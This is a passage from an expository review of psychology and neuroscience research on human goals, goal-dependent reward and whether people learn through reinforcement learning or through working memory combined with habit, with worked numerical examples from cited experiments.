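People also have targets outside the laboratory. In 1997, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues reported evidence that taxi drivers aim for a fixed daily income: New York drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour. Drivers who wanted the most money for their time would work long days when business was good and go home early when it was bad.

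The pattern is difficult to establish because hourly earnings are income divided by hours. A driver who takes $200 in ten hours earns $20 an hour. If the log wrongly records eight hours, the shift looks shorter and better paid, so such errors can make drivers appear to have an income target. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

Henry Farber, another economist, disputed their conclusion. In 2005 he found that drivers' decisions to stop after a trip depended mainly on how long they had been working, and much less on how much they had earned so far. In 2015, using five years of taxi records from across the city, he found that drivers tended to work more when earnings were high. Between these two studies, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng defended a modified account, in which drivers have targets for both hours and income, based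 on what they expect from the day.

The simple income target is a poor description of the typical driver. A defender of set points could plausibly argue that tired drivers go home because fatigue has its own set point, but would then be giving up the more important claim that a set point can govern the desire for money. The argument also wouldn't distinguish the set-point account from ordinary economics, which allows for people getting tired too.

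The compromise effect in shopping is better established, but it is less clear that the desired-state account predicts it. Suppose camera A scores 6 for quality and 4 for cheapness, while camera B scores 4 for quality and 6 for cheapness. A shopper who likes both equally becomes more likely to choose A once the shop adds camera C, which scores 8 for quality and 2 for cheapness. Juechems and Summerfield attribute this to the preference for balance that their model predicts.

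But a preference for balance doesn't explain why adding C changes the choice between A and B. If the shopper's set point is fixed, A and B are each as far from it as before. The model can explain the change only if the set point moves. Suppose the shopper aims for the best quality and the best price in the shop. With only A and B on sale, the set point is 6 for quality and 6 for price, and both cameras are 2 units from it. C raises the desired quality to 8, so A is now 2.83 units away, B and C are both 4 away, and the shopper chooses A. This accounts for the change, but the set point now depends on the cameras on display rather than on a need the shopper already had.

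The effect has other explanations. Itamar Simonson, whose 1989 paper Juechems and Summerfield cite for it, argued that people choose what they can most easily justify, and that a middle option is easy to defend. He found that the effect tended to be stronger in people who expected to explain their choice to others, which a calculation of distances would not predict. A shopper may also treat the range as information, and infer from C's presence that A is an ordinary camera rather than an extravagant one.

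### Staying with a goal for too long

The best behavioural evidence comes from tasks in which people would benefit from abandoning a goal. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked 30 people to fill fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. Each net could hold only one kind of seafood, and participants earned money only for full nets. On each trial, they saw how much of each kind was available and chose one to add to the net. If they switched kinds, they lost what the net already held. The amounts available drifted but sometimes jumped. The number of trials was fixed, so wasted trials cost participants money.

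Suppose a net that holds 100 items contains 60 crabs, and each trial offers 5 crabs or 25 fish. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crabs will take eight more trials, but starting again with fish will take four. To work out when people should switch, Holton and colleagues used a model that simulated many possible sequences of future offers and chose the seafood that filled the net soonest on average. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but participants stayed with their current catch longer than the model did, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled.

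A short-sighted version of the desired-state account predicts this. Taking 5 crabs reduces the distance to a full net from 40 to 35, whereas taking 25 fish increases it to 75. An agent that cares only about its next step toward a full net will therefore keep collecting crabs, and the more crabs it has, the better the alternative must be for it to switch. An agent that planned ahead to fill nets as quickly as possible would switch, whether it thought of this as closing a distance or earning a reward. So the experiment counts equally against efficient reward maximisation and efficient pursuit of the larger goal of filling many nets.

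People may persist with a goal even if progress is not rewarding in itself. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, distinguish a bonus for options that serve the current goal from a filter that makes people ignore everything else. Homeostatic reward would act as a bonus, but the fishing experiment better supports a filter. As the net filled, improvements in the alternatives lost more of their influence on people's decisions than declines in the current offer did. A fixed bonus would make people slower to switch in both cases, but it would not make them less sensitive to one kind of change than to the other.

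In a separate task, the three seafood symbols flashed on a screen and participants had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate with the symbol for their current catch, even though they knew their performance would not affect later offers. Participants with a larger accuracy advantage for that symbol tended to be more reluctant to switch (a correlation of 0.50).

In a second study, Holton and colleagues gave the fishing task to 23 people with brain damage. Four had damage in the part of the vmPFC where activity in healthy people had tracked progress between decisions. These four overpersisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. They also filled nets faster than the other patients, so they weren't choosing at random. The sample is very small, but the result makes it more likely that the region contributes to commitment rather than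 merely reflecting it.

Another possibility is that people repeat a choice because they have made it before. In the fishing task, a fuller net usually means more repetitions of the same choice, so a habit could also grow stronger with progress. An experiment by Chu and Schulz, which Holton and colleagues describe in their review, avoids this problem. People chose between two goals and learned what each would take to achieve either before or after choosing. When they learned this after choosing, both adults and children tended to stick with their goal. They had not yet done anything to pursue it, so neither lost investments nor a habit built up by pursuing the goal can explain the result.

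Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) propose a more exact account of what keeps people going, in which the value of a current goal depends on its "momentum", the progress made so far multiplied by the speed of progress. Someone who has written 80 pages of a thesis at two pages a day has four times the momentum of someone who has written 20 pages at the same pace. Under the simplest desired-state model, in which a full thesis is the only need and both exponents are equal, the next two pages would be worth the same to both writers.

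### Separating a goal from its payment

In most experiments on choice, the option that brings the most reward is also the one that best fits the instructions. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people sometimes to identify the best option and sometimes the worst. Across three behavioural studies and one with brain scans, an option's fit with the current goal explained choices and brain activity much better than its reward value did, although the scans also showed distinct signals of expected reward. The scans are more interesting than the choices, since people asked for the worst option would be expected to choose it. They suggest that brain activity earlier researchers had linked to reward may partly have reflected success at the task.

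To take this further, the experimenter in the zoo study could pay participants for the total number of animals, make sure they understood this, and ask some of them to choose the balance of lions and elephants they would like in their zoo. If these people turned down 4 elephants in favour of 1 lion, the difference in pay would measure how much the balance was worth to them. They might just be trying to please the experimenter, so the experimenter could have a computer assign the same balances to other participants. If people gave up more money for a balance they had chosen than for one they were assigned, adopting the goal would itself have affected their choices.

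The most distinctive prediction of the desired-state account is that going past the set point is a step in the wrong direction. Suppose a participant wants exactly 10 lions, has 10, and can take 3 more for extra pay. The participant should need a higher payment to accept them than to accept 3 lions when the zoo has only 7. The experimenter could then change the desired number to 13 and see whether the participant immediately wants the extra lions, before any new feedback, as the salt-deprived rats immediately approached the lever they had avoided.

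Such results would rule out a model that treats pay as the only reward, but not RL with a homeostatic reward.

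## How goals arise and make outcomes rewarding

People have no innate desire for virtual lions, and outside a psychology experiment the lions lead to nothing that anyone needs. If a player finds a tenth lion rewarding in itself, the goal of having ten lions must have made it rewarding. The desired-state account requires that people can make almost any outcome rewarding by adopting it as a goal, but it does not yet explain why they adopt one goal and not another.

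People want an end for itself and a means for what it leads to. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, translates this distinction into RL. An end has a nonzero reward, while a means has a reward of zero, but a planner may still choose the means because the transition function links it to an end. For example, if a chocolate bar has a reward of 10 and opening the fridge leads to one nine times in ten, then opening the fridge has an expected value of 9, even though its own reward is zero.

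Psychologists usually divide rewards into primary rewards, such as food, which meet a bodily need, and secondary rewards, such as money, which gain value by association with primary ones. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) argue for a third kind, which is rewarding only because of the person's current goal. Pan, Molinaro and Collins give the example of tic-tac-toe in *When 0 is good*. A cross usually marks a mistake, but someone playing crosses is pleased to see three in a row, and didn't need to learn by association to find them rewarding.

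### Learning from an image that instructions make good

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether such outcomes can drive learning. Participants had to learn which actions led to a goal. Each goal was an abstract fractal image that they saw only once, so it couldn't have gained value through repeated pairing with anything. Participants still learned, and the images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), suggests that prefrontal regions involved in executive control, which includes keeping a goal in mind, help shape these signals.

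The brain signals don't show that the images had become ends. Dopamine cells also respond to a light that predicts juice, and an animal may want the light only for the sake of the juice.

People learn less well from goal images than from points. McDougle and colleagues thought this might be because participants sometimes failed to memorise or recognise the goal image. In a close replication, Molinaro and Collins found that participants recognised the goal images extremely well but still learned less well from them. They propose instead that keeping a goal in mind uses up working memory that would otherwise help with learning.

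In Molinaro and Collins's experiments, participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, and each picture appeared 12 times in a block. In some blocks, a correct response earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each trial began with two images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and a correct response produced the goal image. Participants then pressed a separate key to "collect" the outcome if it was the one they wanted, as a check that they had recognised it.

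The first experiment, with 54 participants, varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. Even with one pair, participants were less accurate than when they learned from points, by 3 to 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval; d = 0.41, the difference in standard deviations). Accuracy fell further as the number of pairs rose (p < 0.001), though participants recognised the goal images equally well however many pairs there were. The drop is surprising because only one pair mattered on any trial, so someone who remembered the pair they had just seen would have done as well with four pairs as with one.

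Molinaro and Collins conclude that participants were trying to build a single reward function for the whole block. They call the process compression, and it works in four steps:

1. The participant keeps the current goal image in working memory and compares each outcome with it. A match counts as a reward of 1 and a mismatch as 0.
2. After several trials, the participant notices a feature that all the goal images share and the nongoal images lack, such as being purple.
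3. The rule "purple means 1, anything else means 0" replaces the separate images and drops every detail that makes no difference to the reward.
4. With practice, the rule passes into long-term memory. The participant can now apply it without effort, and working memory is free for learning which key goes with which picture.

More images could also cause more confusion, so the second experiment kept their number constant. In each block, its 51 participants saw eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. Four of the figures were goals. In compressible blocks, one feature identified the goals, which might be the four full figures, for example. In incompressible blocks, the goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Knowing one or even two of a figure's features then gives no clue to whether it is a goal.

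This second set does have a short rule: a figure is a goal if it has an odd number of the properties "full", "orange" and "diamond". But few people would think of that rule, so whether a person can compress a goal depends on which rules people find easy as well as on whether a short rule exists.

Participants learned better in the compressible blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage points (d = 0.54). Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, so repetition can't explain the difference. But participants were much better at recognising goals in the compressible blocks (d = 1.40), and someone who mistakes a nongoal for a goal will learn the wrong key. Molinaro and Collins answer that participants with a larger recognition advantage in these blocks did not have a reliably larger learning advantage (a correlation of 0.17). The learning advantage also remained after they controlled for recognition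 errors the last time the same picture had appeared. So recognition errors probably contribute to the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

The evidence is weaker for the last step, in which the rule passes into long-term memory. Participants who collected outcomes faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, as expected if a rule had become automatic. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead have caused the faster collection, since someone who already knows the right key expects the goal image and can collect it sooner. However, in a further experiment where the goal images stayed the same across blocks, participants eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points.

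Instructions can even reverse the usual meaning of points. Pan and colleagues told 90 people to aim for "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time when aiming for +1 and 77% when aiming for +0, a small drop given their lifelong experience that more points are better. A mixture of working memory and habit fit their choices better than a mixture of working memory and RL, so a goal may guide learning without producing a reward that enters the delta rule.

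Rigoli questions whether instructions create ends at all. Participants may pursue a fractal image only to please the experimenter, in which case the image is a means to social approval. However, Molinaro and Collins found that when the goal images stayed the same, participants went from being indifferent between the goal and nongoal images to increasingly preferring the goal images. This suggests that the goal images became ends, but repeated pairing with success or approval could also explain it. A better test would be to tell participants the study is over, leave them alone with the computer, and see whether they still press a key to bring up the goal image.

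### A goal as a program that keeps score

A person can see at a glance whether an image is purple, but many goals depend on how a person reaches an outcome. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose in *Goals as reward-producing programs* that such a goal is like a small computer program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score.

To collect examples, they asked people to explore a child's bedroom full of toys in a virtual environment and invent a game for one player. They translated each of the resulting 98 games into a program by hand. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

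A program for this game has to check first that the player is on the rug holding a block, then that the block is moving with nobody holding it, and finally that it comes to rest on the desk. Throughout, the player must stay on the rug and the objects on the desk must stay intact. If each successful throw earns one point, a player who makes three successful throws and breaks something with the fourth scores 3.

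Someone could also walk over to the desk and put the block down. The room would end up in the same state, but the player would score nothing. The simplest desired-state model would treat both players the same, because it measures only the distance between the present state and the desired one. Davidson and colleagues handle this by having their software track which steps the player has completed. If that record counts as part of the agent's state, the goal is still a reward function, though a more complicated one, and a standard RL algorithm can learn from the score.

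The programs captured much of what the inventors meant. When Davidson and colleagues ran them on recordings of the inventors' own play, 56 of the 98 inventors had done everything their program required, and 86 had done at least one part of it. People built their games largely from shared pieces, such as holding a ball and then throwing it. Of the 126 kinds of piece in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all uses, and half appeared only once.

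Davidson and colleagues then had a computer model recombine such pieces into new games. A hundred people rated how human-like the games seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's games that were similar in type to a participant's game scored 2.67 on average, close to the 2.81 for the participants' own games. The model's games of types that no participant had invented scored 2.12.

These results show that programs can describe playful goals, but they don't show that people store goals as programs. The instructions also favoured the theory by requiring every game to have a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school". In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) also criticise turning every goal directly into a reward function.

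A program also can't explain why anyone would want a high score. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in one supermarket's car park. A program that tracked his progress would be easy to write, but it would not explain why he wanted to do it.

### Ends that began as means

Rigoli thinks people are born with some goals, including food, avoiding pain, company and satisfying curiosity, and acquire others in at least two ways. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes attractive after repeatedly preceding something good.

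Rigoli's main evidence is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. When they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, the rats still pressed it. He concludes that the rats wanted the cue for itself, since the sugar water it predicted was no longer attractive.

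Ordinary temporal-difference learning explains this result without adding the cue to the rats' reward function. Suppose training has given the cue a stored value of 0.8, and that pressing the lever has a value of 0. Making the rats sick changes the sugar water's reward, but not the cue's stored value, because the cue has not appeared since. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first press of the lever then produces a prediction error of

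0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72

The error is positive, so the rat learns to press, although the only reward it has received is sugar water. Rigoli agrees that the cue first gains a stored value of this kind, but argues that the value later becomes part of the reward function that guides planning. The experiment doesn't show this second step. The rats may also still have expected something vaguely pleasant to follow the cue, as in Dayan and Berridge's account of defocusing.

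An experimenter could test this by letting the rats discover, at a time when they weren't seeking the cue, that pulling a chain now produced it and pressing the lever no longer did. A rat whose goal was the cue should then go straight to the chain, because it could work out how to get the cue. A rat with only stored values would have to learn the value of pulling the chain by trial and error.

Another difficulty is that conditioned reinforcers tend to lose their power after appearing repeatedly without the original reward. A stored value should fall each time the expected reward fails to arrive, but the same decline is surprising in something valued for its own sake. If someone stopped loving music once it no longer brought them praise, most people would say that they had wanted the praise.

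Still, the process may explain how people come to care about things far removed from any bodily need. Cues that predict only other cues tend to keep their appeal even after the food they ultimately lead to has lost its appeal. Perhaps the more steps there are between a cue and an innate reward, the less the cue's appeal depends on that reward. Rigoli suggests that this could be useful, because planning every action back to food and safety would be far too much work, and it is simpler to treat money as good without remembering why.

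Even so, a laboratory cue is much more concrete than a moral value. Rigoli speculates that someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents may infer that they value respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He stresses that nobody has tested this.

### Ends taken from other people

In the second way of acquiring ends, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, a person infers what somebody else wants and starts to want it too. This differs from copying a method for getting something one already wants, as when a child who likes sweets sees a friend get some by saying "please" and learns to do the same.

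Rigoli thinks the best evidence comes from a study of children aged three to five. At first, giving them a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs improved the observers' performance.

Since the children had never received anything in exchange for a disc, Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the discs for their own sake. But a child could easily assume that anything adults keep handing out must be useful, or could want discs because the other children have them. The study would be more convincing if the children had kept working for discs after learning that the discs were useless and that nobody else wanted them any more.

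Rigoli acknowledges that one experiment fits poorly with his proposal, which predicts that seeing others want something can create a new desire for it. In the experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they were already interested in it. The story may only have reminded them of a goal they already had.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, use conditioned reinforcement and imitation to explain why values differ between societies. A society's structure determines which experiences people have repeatedly, and so what they learn to value through conditioned reinforcement. People also adopt the ends of those around them, especially those who seem similar to themselves or have high status. When a society changes, new experiences change what people value, while imitation slows the change by passing on the old values.

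Rigoli and Lennon's main example is a serf in medieval France. The local lord runs the courts and punishes disobedience, so the serf comes to value obedience to authority. The serf also sees other serfs obeying, and probably imitates them more than the nobles, who seem like a different kind of human. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that people today are more likely to adopt the goals of the rich, because modern societies describe all citizens as equals.

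The serf's experiences and values are hypothetical, and a serf threatened with punishment could just as well be obeying to stay out of trouble. Historians would need to find out whether serfs kept obeying when the lord could no longer punish them. Even continued obedience would be hard to interpret, because habit or religious belief could also explain it.

### A means, a borrowed wish or an arbitrary choice

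Rigoli counts Juechems and Summerfield among the theorists who assume that ends are innate. That is somewhat unfair, since they extend their model to status and moral worth and suggest that some goals come from friends or advertising. But they say little about how this happens, which Rigoli's two processes are meant to explain.

The accounts differ most over goals that start out as means. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people adopt some goals because they serve simpler ones. For example, the student might choose law because it leads to a good income. If law is only a means, she should lose interest once she learns that lawyers earn much less than she thought. On Rigoli's account, years of praise for her plans may have made being a lawyer attractive in itself, so she might carry on. An aunt she admires could have had the same effect without any praise.

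Experimenters could test this in people as they do in rats, by removing the benefit that first made a goal attractive. The evidence that people stick with goals for too long doesn't settle the question, because they can also be slow to give up something they value only as a means.

Juechems and Summerfield also allow that some goals are partly arbitrary and become tied to a person's identity. Rigoli has no similar category, and Wild's car park shows why one might be useful. It is hard to think of an innate reward that could have followed parking in a particular space, or of anyone Wild could have been imitating. Rigoli could reply that people are born with a taste for novelty and challenge, which any unusual project would have satisfied. That may be true, but it would explain only why Wild took up an unusual project, and the choice of this one would still be a matter of chance.

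### Whether goals can still explain rewards

In experiments with fractal images, the experimenter sets the goal in advance, which avoids the circularity of explaining goals and rewards in terms of each other. But these experiments don't show why participants accept the goal. The most likely reasons are course credit, payment or a wish to be helpful, all of which are familiar kinds of reward.

Rigoli's account avoids the circularity in a different way, by appealing to a person's past. Before the person shows any sign of having the goal, a researcher could record what they have experienced and whom they have watched. Goals acquired through conditioned reinforcement trace back to innate rewards. Imitation explains how goals spread better than how they begin, because the person being imitated must have got the goal from somewhere.

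In everyday life, however, hardly anyone has such records. Rigoli considers a boy who wants to play basketball. He may want to because others have praised him for playing, or because his friends all want to play, and Rigoli concedes that it is probably impossible to know which explanation is right. For almost any goal, a person will have received some praise or had some friend who shared it. Unless researchers start following people before they adopt a goal, the theory can account for whatever the researchers find.

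Just as the reward for salt in the salt experiment was r(o, b), with b the state of the body, the reward for a goal-dependent outcome can be written as r(o, g), where g is the person's current goal. When the person switches from seeking +1 to seeking +0, g changes but the function stays the same. As with the rat's sodium, the formula is informative if researchers can find out what g is without looking at the choices they want to explain. Otherwise, a theorist could always invent a goal to fit what someone did.

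The experiments also show that people learn less well from four goals than from one, and less well from an awkward rule than from a simple one. The formula alone would not predict these limits, which show that people can't rewrite their reward functions without difficulty. A theory of goal-dependent reward can therefore be right about what someone wants and still mispredict how fast they will learn.

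The formula doesn't help someone choose between goals. If g is "become a lawyer", becoming a lawyer has a reward of 1 and becoming a doctor has a reward of 0. If g is "become a doctor", the rewards are reversed. A student who hasn't yet decided therefore can't use these rewards to compare the two careers. She needs a standard that doesn't depend on either goal, or she has to choose without such a standard.

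## Working memory and habit as a substitute for learned values

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, people aiming for "+0" seemed to learn through working memory and habit, without using stored values. Collins (2025) argues in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that people learn from ordinary rewards in the same way. If so, they don't learn by updating estimates of value, at least in tasks of this kind. They could still have a reward function, because remembering that a key was "correct" helps only someone who already counts being correct as good.

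### A task that overloads memory

As in the experiments with goal images, participants learn which of three keys to press for each picture, such as a cat. The screen shows whether each press was correct, and participants know that each picture's correct key stays the same throughout a block. A block contains two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times in mixed order.

The number of pictures matters because working memory can hold only a few things at once. A delta-rule learner keeps a separate estimate for every combination of picture and key, so after five presentations of the cat, it should know the cat's key equally well whether the block contains one other picture or five. But people are close to perfect almost immediately with two pictures, and they learn more gradually as the number of pictures increases. The difference between small and large blocks shows how much memory contributes,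 and the learning that remains when memory is overloaded must come from something slower. Forgetting during the longer gaps between presentations in larger blocks doesn't fully explain this difference, since a model with forgetting but no capacity limit fit significantly worse.

Collins and Michael Frank introduced the task in 2012, along with a model in which the slower process was RL. Researchers have since used models of this type to argue, for example, that people with schizophrenia learn slowly mainly because their working memory is poor. The 2025 analysis examines whether the slower process is RL.

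It covers 594 people in seven datasets. Six use the task as described, each with a different group: 79 adults; 40 people wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity; 26 people in a brain scanner; 300 people aged 8 to 30; 85 people (49 with schizophrenia); and 30 people who spent half the blocks trying to avoid losing points. In the seventh, 34 people received feedback that was sometimes misleading.

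### Which mistakes people repeat

With three keys, every picture has two wrong ones. Suppose J and L are both wrong for the cat, and a participant has pressed J three times and L once. With a starting estimate of 1/3 and a learning rate of 0.1, a delta-rule learner now assigns J a value of 0.24 and L a value of 0.30, so its next mistake should tend to be L. The more often a learner driven by prediction errors has pressed a wrong key, the more it should avoid that key.

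For every mistake, Collins counted how often the participant had already made the same mistake with that picture and how often they had made the other one. In small blocks, people clearly favoured the mistake they had made less often. This preference shrank as the number of pictures grew, and it had almost disappeared at six pictures in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size.

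Late in learning, the preference reversed in two datasets, the one that included patients and the one with 300 children and young adults, whose largest blocks had five pictures. When these participants made a mistake in a large block, they tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often before.

Careless pressing would also make the two mistakes equally likely, but enough of it to hide the avoidance would have made participants much less accurate than they were. Letting the models favour a particular key regardless of the picture did not help either.

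### A memory for outcomes and a habit

Models that combine memory with RL predicted that people with six pictures to learn would still clearly avoid their earlier mistakes. They predicted this even when the RL process ignored wrong answers completely, because an overloaded memory still helps people avoid some mistakes. To cancel that effect, the slow process that works alongside memory has to make people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

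Collins therefore let the slow process treat a wrong answer as though it had earned some reward. The best model treated it as though it had earned as much as a correct one. For a single picture, with M(a) as the memory strength of key a and H(a) as its habit strength, the model works like this:

1. Memory stores the outcome. M(a) becomes M(a) + η(r − M(a)), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a correct answer η is 1, so a single trial is enough. After a wrong answer η is b, a number between 0 and 1.
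2. Memory fades. On each trial, the strengths for all other combinations of picture and key move a fraction φ of the way back to 1/3, the strength that represents a guess.
3. Habit strengthens the key pressed. H(a) becomes H(a) + α(1 − H(a)), with α multiplied by b after a wrong answer.
4. The two processes share control. The probability of pressing a is w × P_memory(a) + (1 − w) × P_habit(a), where w = ρ × min(1, C/n).

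C is the number of pictures that memory can hold, n is the number in the block, and ρ is the person's general reliance on memory. Each process converts its strengths into probabilities through the softmax rule, with β fixed at 25. The full model adds occasional random presses and a tendency to repeat the last key.

The habit rule is the delta rule with r replaced by 1, so H measures how often the person has pressed a key in response to a picture and no longer estimates value.

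Suppose K is the correct key for the cat, α is 0.1 and b is 1. The participant happens to press J first. Remembering that J was wrong leaves K and L equally likely, and the participant tries K. The participant then remembers that K was correct and keeps choosing it.

| Trial | Key pressed | Habit strength of J, K and L afterwards | Chance that habit alone would press K next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% |
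| 1 | J (wrong) | 0.40, 0.33, 0.33 | 14% |
| 2 | K (correct) | 0.40, 0.40, 0.33 | 46% |
| 3 | K (correct) | 0.40, 0.46, 0.33 | 79% |
| 4 | K (correct) | 0.40, 0.51, 0.33 | 94% |
| 5 | K (correct) | 0.40, 0.56, 0.33 | 98% |

By the fifth trial, the habit process would press the correct key almost every time on its own, although it has never used the feedback. If it alone had chosen the key after the first trial, it would have pressed J again 73% of the time, and each repetition would have strengthened the habit of pressing J.

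The same arithmetic explains the pattern of mistakes. Suppose the block has six pictures, C is 3 and ρ is 0.9, so memory has a weight of 0.45. The next table gives the probability of pressing each wrong key on the second trial, just after the first wrong press of J, if memory has not yet faded.

| Slow process | Presses J again | Presses L, the other wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 10% | 45% |
| RL that ignores wrong answers | 18% | 41% |
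| Habit | 40% | 30% |

Only the habit process makes the old mistake more likely than the new one. With three pictures instead of six, memory's weight would double to 0.9, and even the model with a habit process would press J only 7% of the time and L 46%. The model can therefore produce strong avoidance in small blocks and none in large ones, with no change in how either process learns.

### How complete is the replacement?

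The model that combined working memory and habit fit better in all six datasets than the models that combined working memory and RL. It also reproduced the pattern of people's mistakes, which the other models did not. The mistakes are more persuasive evidence than the fit, because RL models had matched people's overall accuracy well enough for researchers to accept them for years.

However, calling the slow habit process blind to outcomes is a slight exaggeration. If b is 0.5, a wrong answer strengthens a key half as much as a correct one, so the habit process could learn a little by itself. If b is 0, only correct answers strengthen a key, and the habit process becomes identical to the RL process that ignores wrong answers. The two kinds of model therefore differ in degree. Explaining the data on mistakes requires only that wrong answers strengthen a key to some extent.

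Collins also tested a model that combined working memory, habit and RL. It reproduced the pattern of mistakes too, but adding RL didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The result doesn't rule out a small contribution from RL that this task can't detect. In their study of goal images, Molinaro and Collins kept an outcome-dependent process alongside a habit process, though they expected the outcome-dependent process to reflect working memory as well.

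Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig had already proposed in 2019 that habits can form without values, and many RL models included a tendency to repeat past choices. Modellers usually treated that tendency as a nuisance to control for, whereas Collins uses it to explain much of the learning.

Collins simulated an ordinary bandit task with two options and 50 trials to see why researchers could have mistaken habit for RL. A habit process alone performed at chance, however often the better option was rewarded. When it shared control equally with a memory that held only the last outcome of each option, it came to prefer the better option, much as a delta-rule learner would. A task with two options has only one wrong answer, so an experimenter can't check which mistake people repeat. Many bandit experiments that seem to support RL therefore can't distinguish it from this combination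 of habit and memory.

### Feedback that is sometimes wrong

People may rely less on RL when every outcome is reliable, since they don't need to average over many trials. Collins thinks this unlikely, because RL supposedly runs in the background without anyone deciding to use it. The seventh dataset tests this more directly, with 34 participants who learned about three or six pictures at a time. The correct key earned positive feedback on 92% of trials in some blocks and 77% in others, and a wrong key earned negative feedback at the same rates.

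People again learned better with fewer pictures, and the best model again combined memory with a habit process. But Collins had to change the memory process so that it could average over several trials, because someone who remembers only the last outcome will often abandon a correct key after misleading feedback. Collins describes the changed process as an RL-like computation with decay.

This is a substantial concession to RL. The slow process no longer learns from prediction errors, but the fast one does, with the same delta rule as before. Collins has good reasons for calling the fast process working memory, since it forgets quickly and contributes less when there are more pictures. But although the experiment shows that slow, durable value learning is unnecessary here, it does not rule out that people keep a few short-lived estimates of value in mind. With only 34 participants and two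 block sizes, it also provides weaker evidence than the other six datasets.

### What people remember later

The best evidence for RL comes from tests given after learning, when working memory should no longer help. In several experiments, including some of Collins's own, people learned more slowly in large blocks but later remembered the material from those blocks better. In one study, people remembered the correct keys best from blocks of five pictures and worst from blocks of one.

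Prediction errors can explain this reversal. In a small block, memory quickly supplies the right answer, so the outcome is expected and the RL process learns little. In a large block, outcomes stay surprising for longer. A habit process should have the opposite effect, because people press the correct key more consistently in small blocks and so should form stronger habits there.

Hitchcock, Kim and Frank (2025), in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Interact*, used such tests to compare the two explanations. Their 275 participants learned key presses for one to five pictures at a time. For each picture, one key brought a reward, one a neutral outcome and one a punishment. Participants saw each picture five times and took a surprise test without feedback, then saw each picture five more times and took a second test.

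In the first test, people remembered pictures from blocks of three better than those from smaller or larger blocks. The researchers suggest that people hadn't yet learned the largest blocks well enough to remember them. In the second test, block size made no clear difference.

Hitchcock and colleagues had seen an earlier version of Collins's analysis, so they refitted their own data with a habit process in place of RL. The habit model matched the learning curves but fit worse overall than RL, by 500 units of log likelihood with the same number of parameters. That is about 1.8 units per participant, which makes an average participant's 420 choices about six times as probable under RL. The habit model also wrongly predicted, for both tests, that people would remember less from a block with each increase in block size.

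Unlike standard RL, however, the successful RL process had a learning rate that fell when the same picture had appeared very recently, on the assumption that working memory was then handling the task. A model in which working memory's prediction entered the prediction error directly fit considerably worse. So the data support slow learning that weakens when working memory is available, but not the simplest explanation of why it weakens.

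Habit learning still failed when the researchers let it weaken in the same way. They tested this because people generally remember more when practice is spread out, so any process might have done as well with the same adjustment. They also found large differences between people. In the final test, those whose slow learning weakened least remembered small blocks best, as expected from a habit process, while those whose slow learning weakened most showed the reverse.

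The results on punishment bring the two sides closer together. While learning, people who missed the rewarding key came to prefer the neutral key to the punishing one, but they showed little of this preference in the tests. The RL model fit better when its slow process learned nothing from negative prediction errors. Hitchcock and colleagues, like Collins, attribute the temporary avoidance to working memory. Both accounts thus imply that slow learning does little to keep people away from mistakes, though they disagree about whether it strengthens the mistakes.

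RL, which strengthens rewarded actions, and habit, which strengthens all actions taken, could also operate together. Hitchcock and colleagues replaced RL with habit rather than adding habit to RL, so their comparison doesn't test this. Collins tested the combination, but only on choices made during learning. The obvious next step would be to fit a model with working memory, RL and habit to both mistakes and later tests.

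### A drug that speeds up learning

If dopamine carries the prediction errors of RL, a drug that increases dopamine signalling should speed up the slow process. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave 100 adults methylphenidate, which blocks the reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline, sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and a placebo in separate sessions. They also used brain scans to measure how quickly each person produced dopamine. Participants learned about sets of two to five pictures.

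Methylphenidate made people more accurate, and they gained more from each previous correct answer (β = 0.20, p = 0.004). The researchers interpret this as faster RL. But people also press the correct key each time they answer correctly, so faster habit formation would produce the same result. Collins, who also co-authored the drug study, notes that some dopamine signals resemble habit updates more than reward prediction errors.

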